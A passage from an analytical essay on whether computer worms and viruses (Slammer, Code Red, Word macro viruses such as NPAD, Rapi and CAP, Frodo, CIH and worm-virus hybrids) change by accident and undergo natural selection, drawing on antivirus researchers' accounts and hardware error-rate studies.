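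Unit 42 linked the April 2026 waves through shared details that two programmers are unlikely to invent independently, including a custom cipher with the same starting number. After the source code became public, Unit 42 warned against identifying the attacker from such details alone. The details still show that a new version derives from the old one, but any competent person could have made the new version.

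ITPro's *Is Shai-Hulud back?* reports that four npm packages in September 2026 contained a Shai-Hulud payload with the same hash as the one from May, 111 days earlier. A hash is a short value calculated from a file's contents, so the two payloads were almost certainly identical. This is weak evidence that the worm copies itself accurately, since somebody may have kept the file.

Code Red's corrected seed is the clearest case of a repair by hand, though the evidence is a little weaker because sources disagree about what else changed. Staniford and colleagues confirmed the new version by disassembly, which translates machine code into readable instructions. They report that it also stopped defacing websites and began attacking the White House site. Three changes at once would almost rule out an accident. But CAIDA says the seed was the only difference, and both CAIDA and Chen and Robert describe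 the White House attack as part of the first version.

The change to the seed alone is still strong evidence that a person made the variant. Random damage to a fixed number would most likely produce another fixed number. That variant would have a new list of addresses, but its descendants would all share the list and get stuck in the same way. For the seed to vary, the program had to take it from something that differs between machines. An accident could conceivably cause that, as Slammer's leftover value suggests, but the first version had probably made only a few hundred successful copies in which it could have happened. It is unknown whether the original author or someone else made the repair.

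The code is the only evidence that a person wrote Slammer. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that nobody claimed the worm or found the first infected machine. Much of the code came from a published exploit, a program that demonstrates how to attack a flaw. The paper also describes a wrong number in the random-number routine. The worm's author seems to have tried to make a number negative by flipping all its binary digits but left out the final step of adding one, which is an easy mistake to make by hand. However, the result differs from the correct number in just one binary digit, so a single flipped bit in a damaged copy would have produced the same value.

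A human slip is more likely because the same short routine contains two other mistakes, an addition that should have been a subtraction and the wrong instruction for clearing a register (one of the processor's small storage slots). Three random changes to the code are unlikely to have landed so close together and left the worm working. If the damage had happened after release, copies with the correct number should also have turned up.

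## How macro viruses changed by accident

Macro viruses provide much better evidence of accidental change than Slammer's one wrong digit. By the late 1990s antivirus researchers had thousands of variants to compare, and in several cases they found the exact fault that had turned one virus into another. Their accounts are the strongest evidence that working variants can arise without anyone writing them.

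The evidence also concerns widespread viruses. *Big Macro Attack* dates the discovery of macro viruses to July 1995 and cites a 1997 National Computer Security Association survey in which they accounted for 80 per cent of virus attacks on participating companies.

### Copying by name

The early Word viruses attacked Word 6 and Word 7, which ran macros in a language called WordBasic. A macro could be stored in a document or in the global template, a file that Word loaded every time it started. A macro's name could determine when Word ran it. For example, Word ran a macro called AutoOpen when somebody opened the document that contained it, and ran a macro called FileSaveAs in the global template in place of its own Save As command.

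Muttik (1999) describes the usual cycle in *Macro Viruses*. When someone opens an infected document, Word runs an automatic macro that copies the whole virus into the global template. The virus is then present in every later session and copies itself into other documents as the user opens, saves or closes them.

Most macro viruses copied themselves with one instruction per macro, which gave only the macro's name. Word copied whatever macro it found under that name without checking the contents, and replaced any macro of the same name at the destination. An accident could therefore damage, delete or replace one of the virus's macros, and the rest of the virus would often go on copying whatever was left. This is why Bontchev's rule counts a different working set of macros as a different virus. Researchers gave the variants in a family letters, so Rapi.A is the first known version of a virus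 called Rapi.

### Damage during copying

The simplest accident was corruption, in which random garbage overwrote part of a macro. In *Mushy Mutating Macros*, the antivirus researcher Dave Chess reported that this happened surprisingly often and suspected a bug in Word or similar programs. Muttik found one in Word 6, whose faulty routines for copying macros gave unpredictable results if there was any error in reading or writing a disk. If a user removed a floppy disk too early, for instance, parts of the new copy would be wrong and Word would give no warning.

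The virus NPAD, which Virus Bulletin (1996) described as spreading rapidly in November 1996, produced more of these variants than any other family the researchers describe. Chess counted over 70 variants and attributed virtually all of them to simple corruption. By October 1999 Muttik knew of about 200 and attributed all but the original to Word's copying fault. Neither explains how he checked the variants, but they agree on the cause, and it is unlikely that anyone deliberately wrote 200 slightly broken versions of one virus.

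NPAD had about 100 lines of code, and roughly half of them belonged to a payload that rarely ran. If each accident spoiled a single random line, about half the damaged copies would still spread, so 200 surviving variants would imply around 200 others that could not spread. The real survival rate could have been lower, because some accidents garbled an entire macro, or higher, because a virus could often still spread with damage to lines that ran.

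Bontchev gives several reasons for this tolerance. Word interpreted a macro line by line, so a damaged line did no harm until Word reached it. Only about one line in each macro did the copying, so random damage usually landed elsewhere. Virus writers also often used an instruction that told Word to ignore errors and continue from the next valid line. With that instruction at the top of a macro, Word skipped garbage that would otherwise have stopped the program.

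Many viruses also had the same copying routine in several macros. A writer who wanted a virus to spread whenever someone used Save, Save As or New could have put the routine in one macro and called it from the others. Most pasted it into each macro instead, which Bontchev attributes to laziness rather than foresight. This duplication could greatly reduce the chance that accidental damage would stop a virus from spreading. If each macro independently had a one in ten chance of being disabled, a virus with three complete copying macros would lose all three about once in a thousand times.

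Machine code tolerated corruption far less well than macros did, which Chess attributes partly to virus writers leaving no wasted bytes. He also points out that macros could contain comments, notes to the reader that the computer ignores, and that corrupting these did no harm. But according to Chess, corruption generally destroyed macro viruses that consisted of a single small macro.

Most of these changes removed something or made no difference, although the loss could matter to the victim. Wazzu.A moved words around in people's documents, and Bontchev notes that a variant that did nothing might differ from it by a single byte, or even a single bit.

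### Losing macros

Some viruses lost parts of themselves as they spread. Researchers called this devolving, and Rapi was the best-known case. Rapi.A put seven macros into an infected document. Because of a bug in one of them, the virus failed to copy some of the others when it spread through the Save command rather than a command such as Save As. The smaller set still worked, but it almost immediately lost more macros, leaving three that kept copying themselves accurately.

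Researchers named the two reduced forms Rapi.A1 and Rapi.A2. The names confused users who opened a document infected with one virus and then found two others in their files. Nobody intended the smaller versions, so they count as accidental variants, but they were far more predictable than a corrupted NPAD because any copy of Rapi.A would shrink in the same way under the same circumstances. Rapi.A2 therefore presumably arose separately on many machines, so finding it in many places would not show that it spread well.

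Corruption and devolving could also combine. The largest macro in Rapi carried the payload, had no part in the copying, and survived both rounds of loss. If an accident damaged it in Rapi.A, the damaged version would shrink in two steps, as Rapi.A did, and Bontchev would have three new viruses to add to his scanner. Damage to a macro that was later lost produced fewer new viruses. Rapi.C shrank to a new form, Rapi.C1, and then to the known Rapi.A2, because the macros that differed between the two lines had been lost by then.

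Some devolved viruses could no longer spread with the macros they had left. Muttik calls these "non-viable", though scanners still had to clean them up. Virus fragments were very common in Word 6, and most could not spread. Muttik attributes them to users deleting some unfamiliar macros, antivirus programs removing viruses incompletely, and Word freezing halfway through copying.

Users could also create a new virus while trying to remove an old one. The Johnny virus included a macro called vGojohnny that did nothing except carry a comment from the virus's author. Chess explains that a user who found this macro suspicious and deleted it would leave the virus working. The version without the macro would then spread from that machine, and any scanner that relied on vGojohnny to recognise the virus would have trouble detecting it.

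### What the disinfector left behind

The macro virus Dzt.A had two macros, called AutoOpen and FileSaveAs in a document and FileSave and FileSaveAs in the global template. Soon after Dzt.A was discovered, researchers found Dzt.B, which lacked FileSaveAs but still spread using the other macro. Bontchev then found that many commercial scanners would create Dzt.B if they did not recognize Dzt.A and the machine was also infected with Concept, the first widespread Word virus.

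The table follows the contents of the machine's global template.

| Event | Macros from Concept | Macros from Dzt |
|---|---|---|
| Concept.A infects the machine | AAAZAO, AAAZFS, FileSaveAs, Payload | none |
| Dzt.A infects it too | AAAZAO, AAAZFS, Payload | FileSave, FileSaveAs |
| The disinfector removes "Concept" | none | FileSave |

Both viruses have a macro called FileSaveAs. When Dzt arrives, its version overwrites Concept's, and the template now holds five macros from two viruses. The disinfector finds a piece of code typical of Concept and concludes that Concept is the only virus present. It then deletes everything with one of Concept's four names. As sets of names, the operation is

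{AAAZAO, AAAZFS, FileSave, FileSaveAs, Payload} − {AAAZAO, AAAZFS, FileSaveAs, Payload} = {FileSave}.

The deleted FileSaveAs belonged to Dzt, and the remaining FileSave is exactly what Dzt.B puts in a template, so the computer is still infected although the user believes it is clean. The macro copies itself from the template into a document as AutoOpen, and when someone opens that document on another machine, it installs itself there as FileSave. The disinfector had the same flaw as the viruses, because it identified macros by name and ignored their contents.

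Bontchev does not say whether the copies of Dzt.B in circulation came from a disinfector. Muttik and Chess both report that either of Dzt's macros could spread without the other, so a crash or a deletion at the wrong moment would have had the same result. Still, a disinfector could produce Dzt.B, because every step follows from how the two viruses and the scanner worked.

This accident can also happen with only one virus. Suppose a scanner can detect a virus with macros {A1, B1, C1}, and someone rewrites A1 and C1 to make {A2, B1, C2}. The scanner recognises only B1 and deletes it. If {A2, C2} can still spread, perhaps because an error-trapping instruction lets Word continue past the missing macro, the scanner has created a third virus. Bontchev proposed that scanners identify every macro exactly and, if any were unfamiliar, remove nothing and ask the user for a sample. Muttik pointed out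 to him that a virus writer could deliberately design a virus so that a scanner's deletions would turn it into a new one.

### Macros from other programs

Besides losing code through corruption or deletion, a virus could gain it by snatching, which meant picking up a macro that belonged to something else. This happened easily because viruses copied their macros by name. Chess explains that if a disinfector or a crash had removed one of Dzt's two macros, and the next machine happened to have a harmless macro with the missing name, Dzt would copy that macro and carry it to other people's computers.

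CAP's author tried to prevent this and failed. According to Bontchev, a 14-year-old in Venezuela wrote CAP, and it spread around the world within weeks. It made up 28.5 per cent of the incidents in the August 1997 table in Virus Bulletin (1997). To work with Word in any language, CAP put a percent sign in the description of each of its macros and copied every macro whose description contained that sign, instead of copying them by name. As a further precaution, it deleted all the macros in a document before infecting it.

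Because of a flaw in Word, a macro without a description kept the description of the macro it replaced. If another virus installed a FileOpen macro with no description on a machine infected with CAP, the new macro would overwrite CAP's FileOpen and inherit the percent sign in its description. CAP would from then on copy the new macro as one of its own. A legitimate macro package could become part of CAP in the same way.

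CAP could also lose most of its macros and still spread. On an English version of Word it had ten. One, also named CAP, did the copying, seven others only called it, and two were empty. To spread, the virus needed only the CAP macro and any one of the seven. There are 2⁷ − 1 = 127 ways to keep at least one of the seven and four ways to keep or lose the two empty macros, so deletion alone could leave 127 × 4 = 508 working sets, including the complete one. Bontchev thought it would be "plain silly" to call them all different viruses, and he rewrote his definition to count them as one.

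Cebu copied every macro in an infected document, apparently because its author had never seen a document with macros of its own. One of Bontchev's customers suspected a virus and installed ScanProt, Microsoft's free tool against the Concept virus. ScanProt was itself a set of WordBasic macros, so Cebu copied it too and soon spread it through the customer's documents.

Later samples of Cebu contained macros from other packages, and antivirus macros had overwritten two of Cebu's own. Bontchev reports that these samples still spread. This is puzzling because one of the overwritten macros, AutoOpen, was the only one he said copied the virus successfully, and he does not explain how the samples spread without the original.

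Antivirus researchers said that two viruses had "mated" when macros from both ended up in one working set. This happened in the same way as snatching, but the extra macros came from a second virus. Some variants of Showoff contained a macro from Rapi, according to Chess. Muttik also uses "mating" for combinations of a virus with ScanProt, which was not a virus, and says that many such viruses were known. In Office 97, where one module (a unit of macro code) could hold many routines, two viruses could merge inside a single module. The result might stop working if both had a routine with the same name. If one infected documents on opening and the other on closing, they could spread together. In other cases the mixture behaved differently depending on which virus's routine copied it, and it could lose parts as it spread.

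Iliopoulos and colleagues expected useful variants to come from borrowing whole functions, and snatching was a crude version of this. A snatched macro was a complete program, and Word would run it if it had a name like AutoOpen. Bontchev worried that CAP, which was not meant to destroy anything, could pick up a macro from another virus and start deleting files on Friday the 13th. He offered this as a possibility, and neither he nor Chess nor Muttik gives an example of a virus that gained a new way to spread from a snatched macro.

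### Conversion by Office 97

Microsoft introduced Office 97 in January 1997 with a new macro language, VBA5. Word 97 could not run WordBasic, so Microsoft included a converter that translated old macros, including viruses, when a user opened an old document. According to Muttik, Microsoft estimated that the converter succeeded about 90 per cent of the time.

In *The "Pros" and "Cons" of WordBasic Virus Upconversion*, Bontchev listed 2,143 WordBasic viruses known in July 1998, a year and a half after the release of Word 97, and found converted versions of only 94, or under 4.4 per cent. A June 1998 list of viruses in general circulation included just five converted viruses. He thought the main reason was probably that few large organisations had upgraded, but the conversion also broke many viruses. Viruses with encrypted macros never worked afterwards, because Word 97 did not let protected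 macros copy themselves. Conversion also renamed a macro called Exit to Exit_, but the instruction that copied it still referred to Exit, so the virus did not copy it.

Microsoft had also programmed the converter to refuse macros containing text from some well-known viruses, including Concept, Wazzu and NPAD. Microsoft added this check at the last moment, after distributing a great many test copies without it. *The Macro Virus infestation* suggests that somebody using one of those copies opened and saved a document infected with Wazzu.A. The converted Wazzu could then infect the finished version of Word 97, because only the converter made the check.

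Some conversions were deliberate. Bontchev once converted three or four Excel viruses so that his scanner could detect them, and gave no samples to anyone. He later found the same conversions in a collection he received from a virus exchange site. He concluded that the site's owner had seen them in the scanner's list of known viruses and had made them to fill gaps in the site's collection. A converted virus in a researcher's files could therefore have been made deliberately by a collector or accidentally by an office worker opening an infected document.

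Nick FitzGerald, the editor of Virus Bulletin, and Bontchev had a heated argument in its pages over whether conversion made a new virus. FitzGerald held that the original and converted forms were representations of one virus. Bontchev replied that they differed in language, structure and content, as if someone had rewritten a Pascal program in C. A converted virus that still spreads fits the definition of a variant, but FitzGerald had a point, because it does much the same thing as the original.

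The same virus might convert into slightly different programs on two machines with different tab width settings. Conversely, three variants of Wazzu (Q, W and AD) would all become the same Word 97 virus.

A few changes of this kind accumulated. Each time an Excel virus passed from the 1995 format to the 1997 one, the converter added an empty line at the top. Saving in the old format kept that line, so a virus could collect many of them in an office that used both versions. Bontchev advised scanners to ignore the empty lines, whereas Muttik reports that an extra line broke most common viruses. Gambler.A, written for Word 97, gained a blank line in the middle of its code at every replication, for reasons Bontchev could not work out. The number of blank lines was a rough count of generations. These lines were accidental and were inherited by later copies, but they had no effect on what the virus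 did.

### How many variants were accidents

None of these sources gives a count of accidental variants across all families. Muttik comes closest, stating that natural corruption was the main source of macro viruses between 1997 and 1998. He was well placed to judge because he worked in a laboratory that tried to process every new virus, but he gives a figure only for NPAD.

Muttik's statement that corruption was the "main source" of new variants implies a large number. In an article he wrote in July 1997 for Virus Bulletin, Peter Morley of the antivirus company Dr Solomon's put the number of macro virus variants at fewer than 1,200. A year later Bontchev listed 2,143 for WordBasic alone, so at least 940 had appeared in the meantime. If "main source" means more than half, corruption must have produced over 470 of them. NPAD had only about 200 variants even by late 1999, so other families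 would have had to supply at least 270. If Muttik meant only that corruption was the largest of several sources, the number it produced could be much lower.

The totals are unreliable. Bontchev wrote that about a thousand WordBasic viruses existed when Office 97 came out, but *Big Macro Attack* quotes a Virus Bulletin count of 530 macro viruses for April 1997, about three months later. Counts depend heavily on what is treated as a separate virus. Each surviving corruption of NPAD got a new variant letter, and one accident in Rapi could add three entries, while CAP's hundreds of possible macro sets counted as one.

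Other families looked different from NPAD. The antivirus company Kaspersky describes 23 variants of Wazzu besides the original and calls only two of them corrupted. Many of the others have obvious signs of deliberate editing, such as an added comment reading "here's the payload" or a message addressed to someone called Bosco. Several have no payload, which could be due to an edit or an accident. Two more call a missing routine, so Word reports an error, and another two have only slight changes to the code, in one case spaces in place of tabs. Accidents would account for 9 per cent of the variants if only the two corrupted ones are counted, or about a quarter (6 of 23) if these last four are included.

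Wazzu consisted of a single macro, and its shortest variant was only 318 bytes long, so Chess would have expected most corruption to disable it. It was also extremely widespread, partly because infected documents had appeared on Microsoft's website and on several CDs, so many people had a copy to edit. The share of accidental variants therefore probably varied a great deal between families, and the figures for NPAD are weak evidence about macro viruses in general.

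Deciding what caused a given change was also hard. Garbage in the middle of a macro is easy to recognise as damage, but a missing routine may not be. Chess notes that a scanner could not tell random corruption from a new payload that somebody had written, so it would send the sample to a person for analysis. The analyst could usually see what had changed but not always how the change had happened.

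It was also sometimes unclear whether a new variant was intentional. According to Muttik, most new variants in Office 97 came from users who modified a virus they had caught. The new editor made this easy, and the vast majority of the modified viruses still spread, even when the user had been trying to disable them. Those users edited the code deliberately but did not mean to create a working variant. If such cases count as accidental, the accidental share after 1997 could be high, but Muttik does not say how many of the edits were attempts to disable a virus.

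NPAD's 200 variants give the only firm minimum for the share of macro viruses that arose by accident, about 4 per cent of the roughly 5,000 that Muttik counted in September 1999. Including converted viruses that nobody made on purpose and corrupted members of other families would raise the figure by an unknown amount. The share may have been more than half in 1997 and 1998, but that estimate depends on a literal reading of one sentence by one expert.

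Accidental changes could account for a large share of the variants but a small share of the infections. Bontchev suggested in Virus Bulletin that many WordBasic viruses existed only in collections or had arisen locally when Word corrupted a widespread virus, and that updated scanners quickly wiped out the local ones. The August 1997 table records 39 incidents of NPAD but does not identify the variants, so it cannot show whether any damaged version spread better than the original.

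How often these accidents happened also depended heavily on faults in one word processor. Muttik reports that corruption was very rare in Office 97 and no longer produced new viruses. Virus writers could now put a whole virus in one module, so there were seldom separate macros to lose. By October 1999, nobody had reported a working fragment of a virus written for Office 97.

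## Accidental changes and hybrids in compiled malware

Macro viruses tolerated damage largely because Word ran them line by line and could skip anything it could not interpret. Compiled malware runs without such an interpreter. Its author translates the program into machine code, the numeric instructions that a processor runs directly, and distributes only that code. Chess compared machine code to an eggshell, which cracks under any real pressure, and macro viruses to a lump of clay. He wrote that machine-language viruses "hardly ever change by accident, in the field", and that those that do change almost always stop spreading.

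He gave no count to support this, but his reasoning is sound. In these compact viruses, the copying code was mixed with everything else, so damage to an unimportant part was likely to affect an important one too. In the two best-described exceptions, the damage affected code the virus didn't need.

### Damage outside the copying code

Frodo, also called 4096, was an MS-DOS virus that stayed active in memory and infected program files. Its payload was meant to overwrite the first sector of the hard disk starting on 22 September, the birthday of Bilbo and Frodo Baggins. According to Chess, the virus had a bug that occasionally corrupted a small part of its own code at random, and the corrupted part was in the payload. The damaged payload froze the computer instead, and the virus still spread normally for the rest of the year.

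Other descriptions agree that the payload failed but disagree about why. The antivirus company F-Secure reports that the disk-writing code seems garbled in all known versions, while Kaspersky describes that code as missing. According to *4096 Virus*, the freeze comes from a bug that sends the program into a long loop, and the disk sector stored inside the virus still displays "FRODO LIVES" if someone copies it to a diskette by hand.

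Chess's account of random corruption and F-Secure's statement about "all known versions" could both be right if copies inherit the damage. Random damage would leave some copies intact at first, but their share would shrink as the virus spread. If each copy had a 5 per cent chance of spoiling its payload and a spoiled payload never recovered, fewer than 5 per cent of the descendants would still have a working one after 60 rounds of copying. The virus could also have lost its payload once, before anyone caught a sample, or its author could have released it broken. If the garbage differed from sample to sample, that would favour Chess's account, and the damaged copies would then be accidental variants.

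The other case is CIH, a Windows virus that could erase the chip a PC needs to start. Ducklin, in *20 years ago today! What we can learn from the CIH virus…*, attributes it to a Taiwanese university student, Chen Ing Hau, and dates its first analysis to 1998. Iliopoulos and colleagues cite CIH as a virus that escaped most scanners, but could still copy itself, after chance damage to a nonessential part of its code.

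Scanners of the period recognised a virus by a short sequence of bytes from its code. Damage to that sequence could hide the virus, but it would usually also disable the virus if the sequence came from code it needed. If the sequence came from code the virus didn't need, one wrong byte could hide a virus that still worked. This was one reason Chess advised antivirus companies to choose sequences from the code that did the spreading. The success of the corrupted CIH therefore depended as much on which bytes the scanners checked as on the virus.

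Iliopoulos and colleagues call the case verified, and Ször had access to Symantec's samples, but neither source gives the variant's name, its date or the number of infections. The variant is hard to match to those that other companies listed. F-Secure lists four, three of which contain their own version numbers (1.2, 1.3 and 1.4), as an author's successive releases would. The fourth, CIH.1106, appeared in December 2002. The number in the name is by convention the virus's length in bytes, so this variant was longer than the 1,010-byte and 1,019-byte versions, but overwriting a few bytes does not change a virus's length. The corrupted copy may never have received its own name.

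### Copies altered by disinfection or in transfer

Iliopoulos and colleagues also mention copies of worms that escaped detection after a disinfector had treated them or a network transfer had changed them, but they name no worm in either case. *Virus infects worm by mistake* (Botezatu, 2012), written for the antivirus company Bitdefender, explains how disinfection could produce such copies, but only as a hypothetical scenario.

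A worm is an ordinary program file, so a virus that infects program files may infect it too. An antivirus product then removes the virus from every infected file, including the worm's. The repair often restores a program's function without restoring every byte. If scanners recognise the worm by a signature taken from the original file, they may miss the repaired one. When the worm copies its own file, the new copy also has the altered bytes.

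A disinfector could also create a new macro virus, as with Dzt.B, but only if it misidentified what it had found. With the worm, the product identifies the virus correctly and removes it reasonably well. Only the worm's appearance changes, so this is cryptic variation that nobody designed.

Damage during transfer is harder to assess. A connection that drops partway, for example, leaves a shortened file, and whether that file still runs depends on what the missing part contained. Without a named case, nobody can say how many such copies replicated.

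### Viruses that travel inside worms

When a virus infects a worm and no antivirus product repairs the worm, the result is a hybrid, one replicator carried inside another. Iliopoulos and colleagues observed this with the Pinfi virus, which infected worms and spread to new machines with them. They add that security products sometimes failed to recognise the infected worms, which helped both the worms and the virus survive.

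Botezatu describes how the virus Virtob can infect the worm Rimecud. Virtob attaches its code to program files and changes each file's entry point, the place where the computer starts running it. The viral code runs first, then hands control to the original program. If that program is Rimecud, the worm starts as usual and spreads through file-sharing services, USB sticks and shared network drives. Any copy it makes of its infected file also contains Virtob, so the new victim gets two malicious programs, each with its own back door and control servers.

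Botezatu points out that some file-infecting viruses cannot move between computers by themselves. Infecting a worm gives them this ability, which their authors left out. No documented case shows macro viruses gaining as much when they "mated" by combining their macros. Virtob gained the ability to move between computers without any change to its code, because its author wrote it to infect program files and it infected the worm like any other program. People had been carrying infected programs between computers on diskettes since the early 1980s, but the worm carried Virtob faster.

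When the worm Rimecud copies its infected file, the virus Virtob is copied with it. Virtob copies only itself when it infects another program on the same machine. Rimecud can also spread without Virtob, because one of its methods is to send a victim's Messenger contacts links to websites that host malware. Anyone who follows such a link downloads the file stored on the site, which is probably not infected with Virtob.

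If a fifth of Rimecud's new infections came from clean files on websites and the rest from copies of its own file, then after five steps about a third (0.8⁵) of the machines descended from one hybrid would still have the hybrid, and the rest would have only the worm. The hybrid is therefore inherited, but much less reliably than a pair of macros that always copy each other. Inheritance would be complete for a worm that spread only by copying its own file, and absent for one installed from a master file, as Mirai was.

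Virtob can also infect the worm again if it and a clean Rimecud are on the same computer. A thousand hybrids might therefore descend from one accidental infection or result from a thousand separate ones. Rapi's shrunken forms presented the same difficulty. To tell which happened, an analyst would have to look for small differences in the virus that some hybrids share and others do not.

### Bitdefender's count

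Botezatu reports the only published figure for how common hybrids were: Bitdefender's laboratory found 40,000 in a pool of 10 million files, or 0.4 per cent. Virtob alone had infected the worms OnlineGames and Mydoom and a program called Bifrose, among others. She thinks the combinations most likely arose without either program's author planning them.

The 0.4 per cent figure comes from a company that sells protection against such files, and the company published no method. The files presumably came from a laboratory's collection, which is not a random sample of infections. The figure also does not measure the chance that a worm picks up a virus, because the denominator includes files that were not worms. If a virus changes its appearance with each infection, a single pair of worm and virus on one office network could add thousands of different files to the count.

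Some of the 40,000 were probably not hybrids of two replicators. Botezatu calls Bifrose a backdoor Trojan, which usually relies on a person to install it, so infecting it did little to help Virtob spread. Others may have been designed to act as both worm and file infector. Szor (2005), in *Strategies of Computer Worms*, notes that many successful early worms, including Nimda, also infected files. It is unclear whether Bitdefender excluded such cases.

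Bitdefender warned that a hybrid would do more damage than the creators of either program intended. PhysOrg noted in *Bitdefender researchers find evidence of viruses infecting worms* that the company had no evidence that the combination did more harm than the same two programs would do separately on one computer. The company also did not address how often infection broke the worm. This can't be determined from a collection of files alone, because a broken hybrid looks much like a working one until somebody runs it. The share of the 40,000 hybrids that worked is unknown, but even if it were only a tenth, hybrids would still be by far the most numerous accidental combinations on record.

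### How often hardware miscopies a worm

All of these accidents except perhaps CIH's came from software that rewrote a file. Computers also make physical errors, mostly when a memory cell loses its charge and a 1 becomes a 0. Many servers have memory that corrects such errors, but most home computers do not.

In *Unprotected Computing*, Bautista-Gomez, Zyulkyarov and colleagues measured the rate of uncorrected memory errors on 923 small computers in Barcelona from February 2015 to February 2016. Whenever a computer was idle, a program filled up to 3 gigabytes of its memory with a known pattern and checked for changes, covering 12,135 terabyte-hours in total (one terabyte-hour is a terabyte of memory watched for an hour). After excluding one broken computer, they counted over 55,000 independent errors. One computer had more than 50,000, and two others had over 5,000 between them, with each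 computer's errors always in the same bit. The remaining computers had fewer than 30 errors in total.

A 100-kilobyte worm takes up 10⁻⁷ terabytes. If its code stays in memory for an hour before the worm copies it, the chance of an error on a healthy node is at most

(30 / 12,135) × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or one in four billion. Using all 55,000 errors gives one in 2.2 million, almost entirely because of three faulty nodes. An hour is generous for a worm that copies a file from disk, which takes a second or so, but about right for one that runs only in memory and sends out its own running code.

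Faulty memory seems to be fairly common on personal machines. A Firefox engineer who posts as gabrielesvelto reported that about 25,000 of 470,000 crash reports in one week showed signs of a flipped bit. That is a share of crashes, not of computers or worm copies, and faulty computers crash more often. He says many such machines have just one bad bit. A 100-kilobyte worm loaded at a random place in 8 gigabytes of memory would cover that bit about once in 80,000 loads.

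Network transfers have two main safeguards against accidental changes. Ethernet attaches a strong check to each packet, and TCP, the protocol that carries most file transfers, adds a weaker 16-bit sum. However, Jones (2015) explains in *How both TCP and Ethernet checksums fail* that switches recalculate the Ethernet check, so a packet that a switch damages internally can leave with a valid one. Only the TCP sum then protects the data. It catches any single-bit error, but two flipped bits cancel out if they are in the same position of different 16-bit words and flip in opposite directions. For two random flips, the chance of that is 1/16 × 1/2 = 1/32.

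Corrupted data went undetected at Twitter, partly because of a bug in the operating system. According to Jones's *checksum failure is a kernel bug*, on most days no machine in the company's fleet received a packet with a bad TCP checksum. But one faulty switch damaged about 10 per cent of the packets passing through it, and about 0.5 per cent had two wrong bits. A 100-kilobyte worm needs about 69 packets, so the chance of an undetected change as it passes through such a switch is roughly 69 × 0.005 / 32, or 1 per cent.

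| Conditions for one copy of a 100-kilobyte worm | Chance of an undetected change |
|---|---|
| One hour in the memory of a healthy node | at most 1 in 4 billion |
| One hour in memory, averaged over all nodes | 1 in 2.2 million |
| One hour in the worst node's memory, if researchers tested it for a typical 15 terabyte-hours | 1 in 3,000 |
| Sound network, if one packet in a million arrives scrambled with a valid Ethernet check | 1 in a billion |
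| Faulty switch like Twitter's | 1 in 90 |

The one-in-a-million assumption for a sound network is probably far too pessimistic, given Twitter's experience, and an encrypted connection would reject the altered data anyway. A copy that passes between two healthy machines therefore has roughly a one-in-a-billion chance of changing, or less. At the Barcelona average, a worm that infected a million machines and spent an hour in each one's memory would be expected to produce about 0.5 altered copies. A few faulty machines would produce most altered copies, and by Chess's account nearly all of these copies would fail to run.

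A virus like Frodo has more chances to change by accident because it stays in memory and infects file after file, so one flipped bit can enter every copy it makes until someone restarts the machine. If such a virus were 1 kilobyte long and in the memory of a million PCs for eight hours a day, the average rate would give about 13 changes a year, and the rate for healthy nodes about one every 140 years. Memory in the 1990s may have behaved differently, but on these figures a single corrupted CIH is not surprising.

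By the same arithmetic, memory damage after release is an even less likely source of the wrong bit in Slammer's random-number routine. Slammer's code took up only 376 of the 404 bytes in its packet, so even with 75,000 machines infected, the chance that such damage would alter at least one running copy was about 1 in 8,000 per hour at the average rate. The chance was smaller still in the worm's first moments, when far fewer machines were running it.

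## Whether natural selection acted on accidental variants

Natural selection acted on accidental variants by eliminating damaged copies that could no longer spread. Muttik's "non-viable" macro viruses, which had lost macros they needed, did not spread beyond the files they were already in. This kind of selection keeps a virus working without improving it. Accidental variants that spread further than their parents because of the accident are much harder to find, and lineages in which several such accidents added up are harder still.

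### What a proven case would need

To prove that natural selection acted on an accidental variant, an analyst would first need samples of the parent and the variant, and some way to tell which came first, because a virus with a missing macro might be a damaged copy or an early draft. The analyst would also have to show that the difference between them arose by accident, that later copies inherited it, and that no one edited the virus before or after the accident.

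Natural selection also requires that the accident make the variant spread better than its parent. A variant's being common doesn't show this. Rapi.A's bug kept producing the reduced forms and nothing restored them, so they could have replaced the complete virus without spreading any better.

Researchers can test fairly cleanly whether a variant's supposed advantage comes from escaping a scanner. If it does, the variant should outgrow its parent on machines that run that scanner, do no better elsewhere, and lose its lead once the vendor updates the scanner.

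All this would show that selection had favoured one accidental change. To count as wild-evolved, the lineage would need further accidental changes, each building on the one before and helping it spread. A new way of getting into computers probably takes many changes, and selection can assemble them only if the intermediate versions last long enough to change again.

### The known accidents

The table applies these conditions to the best-described cases.

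| Case | Known parent | Inherited accident | No human edit | Spread better because of it | Further changes on top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPAD's corrupted variants | yes | yes | very likely | no evidence | none known |
| Rapi.A2 | yes | yes | yes | no evidence | yes, two losses |
| Dzt.B | yes | yes | uncertain | no evidence | none known |
| Gambler.A's blank lines | yes | yes | yes | no effect | yes, one per copy |
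| Corrupted CIH | family only | yes | yes, by expert judgement | plausible | none known |
| Worms carrying Pinfi | yes, both | in part | very likely | plausible | none known |

No accidental variant both had a likely advantage and kept changing. Rapi and Gambler.A did keep changing, but Rapi's macro losses came from a single bug and stopped at three macros, and the blank lines in Gambler.A had no effect.

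The corrupted CIH is the best candidate for an accidental change that helped a virus spread. Most scanners missed it, which very likely helped it on protected machines. But Iliopoulos and colleagues do not say how well it spread compared with the intact virus, so it may have evaded scanners and still failed to spread. They class this and their other examples as "non-evolution-induced adaptations", which seems right.

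Pinfi gained more than CIH did from the worms that carried it. But Pinfi could keep infecting fresh worms, so hybrids could become common without outcompeting anything, in the same way as Rapi's reduced forms.

CAP varied a great deal and spread widely, but the three reasons Bontchev gave for its spread do not point to selection among its accidental variants. It worked in every language version of Word, it did not cause the odd behaviour when saving files that gave other macro viruses away, and most antivirus products could not remove it properly for many months. The first two were properties of the original program. The third was partly due to CAP's shifting set of macros, which was partly the result of accidents. But the confusion protected every copy of CAP, whichever macros it had, so it did not favour one variant over another.

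Real outbreaks have produced huge numbers of copies but few generations, which gives a first accidental change a reasonable chance and a second in the same line hardly any. A line of descent in Slammer or Code Red averaged little more than a dozen copying steps before the worm ran out of machines to infect, and a macro virus needed somebody to open a document at each step. Iliopoulos and colleagues, however, thought computer viruses would have time to evolve because they reproduce so much faster than bacteria. They cite a laboratory experiment in which *E. coli* gained the ability to feed on citrate after about 31,500 generations, and write that viruses could get through as many within weeks. At one copying step a minute, that would take 22 days.

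### Chess's two arguments

Chess made the best case that selection could favour accidents in macro viruses, and he used two examples.

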